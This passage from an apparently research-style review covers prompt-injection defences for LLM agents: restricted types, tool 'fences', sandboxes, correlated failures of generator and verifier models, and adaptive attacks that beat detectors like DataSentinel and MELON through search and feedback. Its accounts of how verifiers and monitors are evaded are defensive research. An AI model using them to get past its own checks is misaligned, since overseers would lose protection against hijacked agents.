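Their most demanding test used an agent that repairs software after reading public bug reports, which an attacker can write. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It passes on the category of bug, the likely size of the repair and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, its first and last lines, and a role chosen from a fixed list.

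A planning agent that sees only this material writes three repair plans. A judge model, which does read the bug report, compares the plans and returns the number of the best one. A privileged agent then repairs a clean copy of the code. An injection that hijacks the judge could at worst make it choose a poor plan from three that the attacker did not write. Restricting a verifier's output in this way can make it fairly safe for the verifier to read the attacker's text.

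The table gives results without the defence, then with it.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing because the restricted types could hold almost everything they needed. For example, a meeting time fits into a fixed list of time slots. The third agent lost about a third of its successful repairs because bug reports often contain explanations that can't be reduced to a category and some line numbers.

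The types block attacks that depend on delivering a command, such as a request in a bug report to create an extra file. A long list of numbers could still encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. An attacker can still cause a wrong value. Their shopping agent reduces each review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance, and takes the median of each. A malicious reviewer could push a score to zero, which would hardly affect the median of 50 reviews but would decide the result for a product with only one review.

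The types would not help in the payment example, because the attacker's account number and the plumber's are both valid whole numbers. The system needs CaMeL's labels or a list of known payees to tell them apart.

### A proof about withdrawing tools

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proves under what conditions a simple rule for withdrawing tools prevents leaks. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. The paper's framework, PlanTERS, covers agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content. In these agents, a monitor made of ordinary software allows or refuses every tool call.

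The proof needs a definition of security that allows intended disclosures. For example, a calendar assistant might send the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. A rule that nothing it sends may depend on private data would forbid its normal work. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content.

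For a run r of an agent, let Sec(r) be the user's private data, Act(r) the content the attacker supplies and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. Two runs leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The attacker sends the same content both times but sees different results, and so can tell the two secrets apart. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets the real agent leaks.

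The reference agent may reveal the same information in response to different content. If an injection makes the assistant send the user's calendar, the assistant still counts as relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would have led the reference agent to reveal the same information. If the injection makes it send a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email would get the reference agent to reveal that.

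The rule works like this. Let C be the set of tools the agent may use, and R the set of all tools that an injection could call. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor replaces C with

C \ R

which is C with every tool in R removed. Dongol calls this a fence and proves that it makes every plan relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes, provided the monitor never gives the tools back. An agent that handles one request after another can recover its tools only by starting a fresh session, with the old content gone from the model's context.

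In the browser example, the assistant would lose the ability to post comments when it opened the page. An injection could still hijack the model completely, but the monitor would block the comment. For the tools it blocks, the second factor in the joint probability is zero, so the joint probability is zero whatever the first factor is.

The fence has to come before the first untrusted read, because an injection could otherwise act after the agent reads the page and before it gives up its tools. The fence also blocks legitimate work that needs those tools later, such as replying to an email after reading it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tools, so even a monitor that refuses every call counts as relatively secure.

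User approval can keep a tool available, but it has to cover the exact call. If the user only approves sending one message, an injection can use that approval to send a different one. Dongol shows that when the user approves the exact text, only approved messages go out, although their timing can still reveal a little information. For a payment, the user would need to approve the specific account and amount.

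The guarantee for the fence has several limits:

- Each injection must cause a single tool call. An injected program of several steps can leak in other ways.
- The model may obey injections at any point in a schedule fixed in advance, but it can't decide when to obey by looking at private data or at the monitor's refusals.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof also doesn't count leaks through the number of messages sent.
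- A tool's reply can't depend on what the agent asks, which rules out a search engine run by the attacker.
- The proof doesn't cover systems of several agents, errors by the planner, or agents whose model chooses each action as it goes.

The last limit excludes many current agents, including those ActGuard protects. Dongol also leaves out injections that cause harm without leaking anything, such as the redirected payment. A fence would stop that payment by withdrawing the payment tool, but this would also stop the plumber's payment.

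PlanTERS also exposes a gap in labels like CaMeL's. Suppose a plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so a check on the labels of the values sent allows either. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so that the number sent reveals something about them. CaMeL's strict mode should close this gap because it also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet analysed that mode.

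### When a language model reports the verdict

Even when a code-enforced check reaches the right answer, a language model that reports the result can tell the user the wrong one. Huang and Deng studied this problem in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (June 2026). In their experiments, a solver determined whether a logical formula could be true, a separate check confirmed the verdict, and a language model then told the user the answer. The attacker could not affect the verdict but could add text to what the model read.

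Huang and Deng tested five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters in four conditions, with 120 trials in each condition. The injection was either inside the formula or in a note beside it, and its wording was either blatant or subtle. They then repeated the trials with a hardened prompt, which stated that the formula and notes were untrusted and the verdict was authoritative. The table shows how often the user received the opposite of the correct answer.

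| Injection | Ordinary prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant, inside the formula | 70% | 7% |
| Subtle, inside the formula | 47% | 14% |
| Blatant, in a note | 57% | 17% |
| Subtle, in a note | 71% | 18% |
| All four | 61% | 14% |

Hardening the prompt helped much less against injections designed to counter it. Two such injections succeeded in 43% and 22% of trials.

With either prompt, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly in more than half of the successful attacks, but then gave the user the opposite conclusion. A monitor that checked only the repeated verdict would have missed these attacks. Huang and Deng prove that the error rate falls to zero if software works out the conclusion from the verdict and reports it directly, provided the formula correctly represents the user's question.

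The models were small, so the rates may be much lower for current frontier models. The problem could still affect a system like CaMeL. If its policy stops a payment and a model that has read the email explains why, the model might tell the user that the new account is safe. It would be better for software to write the confirmation request, showing the account number and where it came from.

### Limits on files and the network

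A sandbox like the one around Codex applies the same limits whether a request came from the user or an attacker, so enforcing them doesn't require judging intent. This makes it useful against attacks in which a verifier would find nothing suspicious, such as the exercise in which an employee typed the attacker's instructions into Claude Code.

Willison argued in 2023 that an assistant with access to private data should not be able to send web requests to arbitrary addresses. Links and images in its answers can also leak that data, because a web address can contain it and merely displaying an image sends a request to the image's address. Willison therefore proposed limiting links to an approved list and controlling image addresses just as tightly.

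Such limits matter even in a carefully separated design. The quarantined bug-fixing agent, for example, can run shell commands on its copy of the code, so an injection could make it do more than return false line numbers. Jacob and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers. The restricted types control what reaches the next model, but only the container can stop a hijacked agent from damaging other files or sending the code elsewhere.

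A sandbox can also deal with some of the injected programs that the fence theorem leaves out. In Dongol's example, an injected program overwrites a value that the original plan will later send. The fence doesn't stop the leak because the data leaves through a legitimate call. If a sandbox discards everything the injected program writes, the fence is enough again, at least when the attacker can't observe timing.

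An agent restricted to an approved list of addresses can still leak a little private information. Suppose it may fetch only one newsletter. An injection could tell it to request the newsletter if some private value is 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. Someone who can see whether the newsletter request arrives learns whether the value is 0. This is far less than the contents of a file, though an attacker who could repeat the process could learn more.

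Sandboxes help much less when the harmful action uses a permitted route. In the browser example, the hidden text contains an instruction to post a comment on the site the user is already reading, so a network rule that allows the site also allows the comment. The redirected payment would go through the user's own bank, so a sandbox would not stop it, though a spending limit would cap the loss.

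## Do different models fail on the same attacks?

How well one language model can check another depends on how alike the two are, which is not true of defenses such as labels, fences and sandboxes. An obvious precaution is to use a checker from a different developer, in the hope that separately built models will fail independently. Software engineers once had the same hope for separately written programs, and an experiment in the 1980s tested it.

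### Programs written by different people

In N-version programming, a method from 1978, several people write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six never failed, and the worst failed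 on just under 1% of inputs.

If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that more than one program fails on an input is

P(more than one) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails, found by multiplying all the terms (1 − pᵢ), and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 inputs with more than one failure. There were 1,255. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

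Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking the angle between them, but more than one student forgot that 180 degrees counts as well as zero. Students from different universities still made some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame.

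The total also hides large differences between pairs. One program from California failed on fewer than 0.1% of all inputs, but those included all 323 inputs on which one program from Virginia failed. Many other pairs never failed on the same input. A checker's low overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on the inputs that defeat a particular partner.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. They also said that N-version programming could still help, though less than the theory predicts. Some of the method's supporters criticized the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

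Programs written by language models show the same pattern. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) describes a replication in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents from five vendors write 69 programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the acceptance test.

| Programs | Inputs with more than one failure, if independent | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
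| 27 by students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| 13 by coding agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| 18 by coding agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| 17 by coding agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The last three totals are almost identical, which suggests that largely the same inputs caused problems in every language. The shared specification may be part of the reason. Shape of Code notes that people often raise this possibility but that nobody seems to have tested it.

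### From a correlation to a joint failure rate

Suppose two checks each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model fails with probability p = 0.1 and their failures have correlation ρ = 0.25, both fail 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. When the first model fails, the second fails 32.5% of the time instead of 10%.

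A generator and its verifier usually have different failure rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose 20% of attacks hijack the generator and the verifier misses 10% of attacks. If the two failures are independent, 2% of attacks succeed. If the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.25, 5% succeed, and the verifier misses 25% of the attacks that hijack the generator.

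Correlation matters more as failures become rarer. If each check fails 1% of the time and ρ is still 0.25, the joint failure rate is about 0.26%, which is 26 times the rate for independent checks. Reducing each check's failure rate from 10% to 1% therefore cuts the joint rate by a factor of about 13, compared with 100 if the checks were independent.

### Ordinary mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes on ordinary tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

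Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in one of the models, so accuracy seemed to matter more there than a shared developer did.

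The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not a value of ρ, which describes how often they are wrong together. The 60% still matters for verifiers because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

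Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form, their measure is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if they were independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also takes account of which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

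Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges in their study gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, using a more capable checker may lower its error rate but make its errors more correlated with the generating model's.

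A different kind of model may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and other material on 5,003 items that people had already rated. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

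These numbers are high, but they cover only each decision model's most confident errors, which other judges are probably most likely to share. Some may not be errors. On most of the sets with graded scales, Jev and the language models all scored more harshly than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. The Decider is also a retrained version of a Qwen language model, so it is more similar to the other judges than its output format suggests.

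The best estimates of ρ itself come from Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false claims. On false claims, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25. Reading the models' internal activations with a simple classifier, called a probe, did not make the errors more independent. The correlation was 0.28 with the main type of probe. Probing reduced how often two models accepted the same false claim from 13.3% to 9.1%, but this was because the probes were more accurate.

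Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation, ρ, affects only the second term of the formula, and at these error rates the first term is about as large. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a checker for this task would do better to test particular pairs than to assume that a different developer is enough.

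### What an attacker changes

These figures are most relevant to the plausible-action route, where a verifier has to judge an ordinary-looking action on its merits. Two models with the same gaps in knowledge may well both accept a forged address, much as Anthropic's testers and its classifier overlooked some of the same dangerous commands. The figures are a much poorer guide to injections that work by taking control of a model.

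The correlation between two models' failures depends on the inputs as well as the models. Suppose there are 1,000 possible injections, each of two models fails on 100 of them, and 10 defeat both. Independence predicts this overlap, so ρ is zero. That independence protects against an attacker who picks blindly from the 1,000, but one who finds out which 10 work on both models can send only those and succeed every time.

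The two models in a joint attack also have to fail in different ways, whereas both models in the studies above answer the same question and fail by getting it wrong. HiddenLayer's researchers found that text that makes the generator obey may not make the verifier approve.

The causes also differ, since a model usually gets a question wrong because the question is hard or its training data was misleading, but falls for an injection because it treats the attacker's text as an instruction. Developers also train their models against the attacks they know about, and each knows a different set, so the remaining weaknesses could be less alike than ordinary mistakes. They could also be more alike, if this training leaves only the deepest problems. Researchers have to test the same injections on different models to find out.

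### Injections tried on other models

An attack transfers when it is built against one model and also works unchanged on another. Recent studies have found very different rates of transfer.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026) reported some of the highest success rates in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They put pop-ups on copies of real websites. Each looked like a routine notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a page or file that the attacker controlled. They refined the pop-ups against agents running Qwen3-VL 8B, selected the best version of each, and tried these unchanged on Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The selected pop-ups succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs, averaged over the defences in use.

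Before any refinement, the pop-ups succeeded in 89% to 92% of runs on the undefended Qwen agents. If the other two models are about as vulnerable, most of these pages would have worked on them even without tuning on Qwen. The high rate may mainly reflect that all three models click on plausible buttons. The defences also stayed the same when the agent changed, so the test shows what happens when a designer replaces the generator and keeps the verifier.

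*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) found much less transfer. The study replayed 2,018 emails that had succeeded in the LLMail-Inject contest, where each had hijacked the assistant and beaten at least one defence. On gpt-oss-20b, a model that no contestant had attacked, only 128 of 2,052 trials succeeded, or about 6%. On Qwen3-30B, also not attacked in the contest, 7.6% of a subset succeeded.

Whether an attack transferred to new models depended heavily on its type. Emails that used encoding or obfuscation to evade detectors worked on the new models only about 0.4% of the time. Emails that forged conversation roles, so that part of the text looked like a user message or tool output, worked 10% to 30% of the time and accounted for at least 90% of all successes. When attacks succeeded, the models' written reasoning attributed the attacker's request to the user or the system. All chat models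 learn from conversations divided into turns by role, which may be why forging a turn works on so many of them.

Nearly all the attack emails disguised to get past a detector failed when the generator was replaced. The disguise seems to have made them depend heavily on the system they were written for, which supports the argument that it is hard for one text to serve two goals. An attacker who can test against the new generator could still write others.

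But the two models' failures are strongly correlated in the same data. In 1,537 trials run on both new models, the attack succeeded 105 times on gpt-oss-20b and 117 times on Qwen3-30B. If the two had failed independently, about 8 attacks would have succeeded on both, but 62 did. An email that hijacked gpt-oss-20b therefore had a 59% chance of hijacking Qwen3-30B too, compared with 7.6% for all emails. The resulting ρ is about 0.5, twice the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for ordinary claims, even though the two models come from different developers.

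Most attacks can therefore fail to transfer even when two models' failures are strongly correlated. If nearly all the emails fail on both models, but the few that work on one usually work on the other, the transfer rate is low and the correlation is high. The correlation matters more for a verifier, because it only has to catch the attacks that worked on the generating model.

### Strong attacks and weak ones

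In two large public contests, how well attacks transferred between models depended on which model they had first worked on. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants attacked 13 models. They had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep its final answer from revealing it. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

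Of the attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, though they worked on the more vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5 or Grok 4 worked on Opus at most 5% of the time, but on each of the other models more than 10% of the time.

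*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported the same pattern a year earlier, from a contest with nearly 2,000 participants and 22 models.

 

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also found that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, and it warns of correlated failures across different systems. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. The result is consistent with the idea that using a verifier from a different developer helps somewhat, but it covers only one template, and the contest included attacks typed directly by the user as well as indirect injections.

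The asymmetry matters when a designer chooses which model checks which. An attack that hijacks a robust generator is probably strong, so it is likely to fool a weaker checker reading the same text, whereas a robust checker would probably resist an attack that hijacks a weak generator, since that attack may be crude. This favours using the more robust model as the checker, although cost often favours a small one. The inference is uncertain because the contests tested every model as an agent, and ActGuard's tests showed that a model can fall for an injection as an agent and still recognise it as a verifier.

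### Why the transfer rates differ

The three studies that replayed attacks on new models differ in what they replayed and in how hard the targets were to fool.

| Study | Attacks replayed | Transfer rate | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pop-ups refined on one model and selected for success | 84% to 95% | Unrefined pop-ups already worked 89% to 92% of the time on the first model |
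| Russinovich | Emails that had beaten an assistant and a defence | 6% to 8% | About 25% in a sample without the contest's protective prompts |
| Dziemian and colleagues | A sample of successful attacks on 13 models | 2.5% to 53%, depending on the target | 0.5% to 8.5% of all attempts in the contest succeeded |

The setting accounts for much of the gap. The pop-ups made requests that real websites make, and a model could click on them without obviously disobeying its user. The contest emails asked an assistant to send a message its user had never mentioned, and the contest prompts warned the assistant about injections. When Russinovich removed both layers of warning in a test on 256 emails, the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b rose from 7% to 25%, so a good part of the apparent difference between models was due to the prompt. In most of the failed attacks, the model had noticed the attacker's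 request and explicitly declined it.

The way attacks were selected can raise or lower the measured transfer rates. Zhang and colleagues kept the most successful version of each page, which raises transfer if a page that is very persuasive to one model is also persuasive to others. The contest emails were selected for getting past particular detectors, which seems to have favoured tricks that worked only on those detectors. Dziemian and colleagues note that their participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make the models look more alike than they are. Their sample also included attacks that had already succeeded against the model being tested. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those were probably among the 44 that had succeeded against it before.

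In the same study, attacks did not always work a second time on the model they had beaten. A failure on a second model may therefore be due to chance, so researchers should compare the transfer rate with the rerun rate on the first model before they attribute failed transfers to differences in the models' weights.

### Measuring the misses that matter

These transfer rates all compare one generator with another, not a generator with its verifier. The following experiment could measure how often a generator and its verifier fail on the same injections, which is the overlap that matters for a joint attack.

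1. Run a large and varied set of injections against one generator with no verifier, several times each, and record everything the generator reads and does.
2. Keep the runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved.
3. Show those recordings, up to the harmful action, to several verifiers that have the same prompt and inputs but different weights. One should be the generator's own model, one a different model from the same developer, and the others models from other developers.
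4. Adjust each verifier so that all of them block the same share of harmless actions.
5. Compare their miss rates on these successful attacks, and compare each of those with the same verifier's miss rate on the attacks that failed.

The miss rate in the last step is the second factor in the joint probability. If verifiers from other developers miss clearly fewer of the successful attacks than the generator's own model does, different weights make the verifier's failures more independent of the generator's. The experiment would need roughly 200 successful attacks per verifier to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one. The attacks should use different templates, because variations on one template may all succeed or fail together. Repeating the experiment with the untrusted text withheld from the verifiers would show whether weights or inputs matter more.

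The web-agent results already allow part of this. Zhang and colleagues recorded the undefended agents' runs and replayed them through each detector or guard. The success rate with a guard divided by the rate without one is therefore the share of successful attacks that the guard missed. The table shows this share for the unrefined pop-ups.

| Guard | Model behind it | Missed, agent using page structure and screenshots | Missed, agent using screenshots only |
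|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction, which checks actions | The agent's own, Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 66% |
| WARD, larger version, which checks pages | A separately trained guard model | 97% | 99% |
| LLaVA prompt, which checks pages | A different general-purpose model | 100% | 100% |

DeAction, the guard with the agent's own weights, missed the fewest attacks, probably because it compared each action with the user's task while the other two guards looked for signs of injection in pages that contained no obvious ones. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the first kind of agent and 5 of 60 with the second, while the other two raised none. The table therefore does not isolate the effect of weights, but it shows that a separately built model can miss almost every attack that hijacks a generator.

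ActGuard's tests came closer to isolating the effect of shared weights, because they changed the verifier's model and kept its prompt and evidence the same. GPT-4o-mini protected an agent running on the same model at least as well as the three other verifiers did, though its false alarms make the comparison slightly unfair to them. Still, if sharing weights were a serious handicap against fixed attacks, GPT-4o-mini should have missed many more of the injections that had hijacked the agent.

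## Does the protection survive an attacker who adapts to it?

Even if a generator and its verifier rarely fail on the same injection, an attacker needs only one text that defeats both. The attacker can search for that text with an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimised against the particular defence in place. Most of the tests that favour checking models leave out such attacks. ActGuard's test, for example, aimed instructions at the verifier but used a single fixed template.

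### A search under two constraints

Let h(x) be the chance that a text x hijacks the generator, and v(x) the chance that the verifier then passes the result. A test on a fixed set of attacks measures the average of h(x)v(x) over that set. An adaptive attacker wants

max h(x)v(x)

over every text they could write, and this can be high even when the average is low.

How many texts an attacker must try depends on whether they can work on hijacking the generator and getting past the verifier separately. Suppose 1% of the texts they try would hijack the generator, and 1% of those would also get past the verifier. Trying texts at random would take 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which step failed needs about 100 attempts to find a text that hijacks the generator, and can then make small changes to it. If half of those changes spoil the hijack and 1% of the rest get past the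 verifier, the second step takes about 200 more attempts. The spoiled hijacks account for about 100 of these, but the total of 300 is still far below 10,000.

Researchers in image recognition faced the same problem earlier. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and by 2017 several groups had built detectors for these altered pictures. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten of the detectors and beat them all, though two helped on simple images (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017).

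A second neural network, trained to detect altered pictures of handwritten digits, caught 98% of them when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into one function with eleven labels, one for each digit and one for "altered". The "altered" label scored highest whenever the detector raised an alarm, so any picture that received the attacker's chosen wrong digit had fooled both networks. A standard attack on the combined function worked every time, and it had to change the pictures only about 10% more than an attack on the classifier alone.

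This leaves open how hard the search is for text. An attacker with an image network's weights can calculate how to change each pixel, but Nasr and colleagues consider such methods still unreliable for language models, because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Attackers more often have another language model propose new wordings. *AgentWatcher* (2026) tested the monitor of the same name this way. The attacking model read both the agent's and the monitor's responses before each new attempt, so it could work on both constraints at once.

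### What the attacker learns from each attempt

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can adapt, either of which can occur without the other. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises the text after seeing results.

A score is the most useful feedback for an attacker revising a text. If a verifier's confidence that the text is an injection falls from 95% to 80%, the attacker learns that the last change helped, even though the attack failed. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of the detectors it attacked, which is more information than most real attackers would get.

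A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker much less information than a score. Nasr and colleagues say that with only yes-or-no feedback the search is essentially random, so they also had a model read the target's responses and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. But an attacker can also turn yes-or-no answers into a score by counting the successes. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who sees only successes, such as payments arriving in an account. Their search tried each injection on several user requests that led the agent to the same content, and counted how many of those requests the injection hijacked. Six rounds of this search raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a trained injection detector, from zero to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

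*RAISED* (2026) reports that an attack search earned zero reward throughout against most of the defended models it tried. It does not count this as evidence of robustness. That seems right, because a search gets no signal for improving its attacks when every attempt fails in the same way, and a search with a better starting point might have found something to improve.

Attackers can also use explanations as feedback. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers who could and couldn't see the target model's reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when it was visible. A verifier that explains its refusals may therefore help an attacker who can read them, as well as an honest agent looking for a safer action.

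### Twelve published defences under attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Each automated attack repeated the same loop: propose texts, score them, keep the best and use those to propose more. They drew on four kinds of search:

- Gradient methods use a model's weights to calculate promising changes. They used these against only one defence.
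- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its better attempts.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, here with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers work by trial and error. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Six of the defences changed the generator's prompt or training, and the attacks succeeded against each of them about 95% of the time or more. Two of those six defended against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

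The other six were verifiers, including four input detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives the attack success rate for a fixed attack, then for the evolutionary search. The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the effort needed to attack the stronger detectors.

| Detector | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | With GPT-5 Mini | Median queries |
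|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 13 | 0% → 75% | 58 |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 21 | 0% → 75% | 45 |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 30 | 0% → 81% | 81 |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 22 | 0% → 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 46 | 0% → 49% | 82 |

Model Armor is a proprietary Google product, but the other three are small classifiers that don't follow instructions, so the attacks on them didn't depend on a weakness shared by two language models. A verifier that works differently from the generator still misses some attacks, and the search found texts that got past the verifier and also hijacked the generator.

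PIGuard worked best, stopping roughly a third of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. But with PIGuard, the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

The human attackers did better than the search. Each challenge in the contest was beaten by at least one participant. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, people as a group succeeded in all 29 and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once.

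Nasr and colleagues still see a use for detectors, which are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They did not test CaMeL or similar designs because these set their plan before reading the injected text, so the attack would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Checking by running a model a second time

The remaining two verifiers watch what a text does to a model, which might seem harder to fool than a search for suspicious wording.

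*DataSentinel* (2025) checks text by passing it to a second model with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the second model repeats the key, the system treats the text as clean. If it doesn't, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. The developers trained this model to be especially sensitive to injections, and reported that it missed at most 7% of them across nine existing attacks.

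Nasr and colleagues attacked the defense with reinforcement learning, using a reward with one term for each constraint. The first measured how likely the generator was to give the attacker's answer. The second, weighted 1.5 times as heavily, measured how likely the second model was to repeat the key. Almost all early attempts failed, but partway through training the attacking model found a few partial successes and quickly refined them.

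By the end, the attack got past the detector in every case. The generator performed the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The attacker didn't need to learn the key, as long as the second model still repeated it. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that this kind of detection has a structural flaw that further training cannot easily remove. The detector tests whether a text hijacks a model that is repeating a key, but the attacker needs the text to hijack a model that is doing a different task.

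*MELON* (2025) runs the agent itself twice. The first run is the normal one. In the second, the system replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the same tool results. If the agent sends an email in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from the tool results and not from the user. MELON raises an alarm if

sim(c, m) > θ

for any tool call c in the normal run and any tool call m in the second run. Here sim measures how similar the two calls are, and θ is a threshold.

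To beat MELON, an injection has to cause the harmful call in the normal run but not in the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence, because some of the texts it found happened to work only in the normal run. When given full details of the design, the search soon found texts whose effect depended on the model's current task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

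### Looking for a secret that the software already knows

Some checks are much harder to bypass through repeated attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. An attacking model tried to extract three secrets, including an access token, from another model's system prompt. The attacker was the user, so this was direct injection. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with safety filters off. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and used the replies to plan the next round, for up to 500 rounds.

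The table shows when each defence first suffered a near-complete leak.

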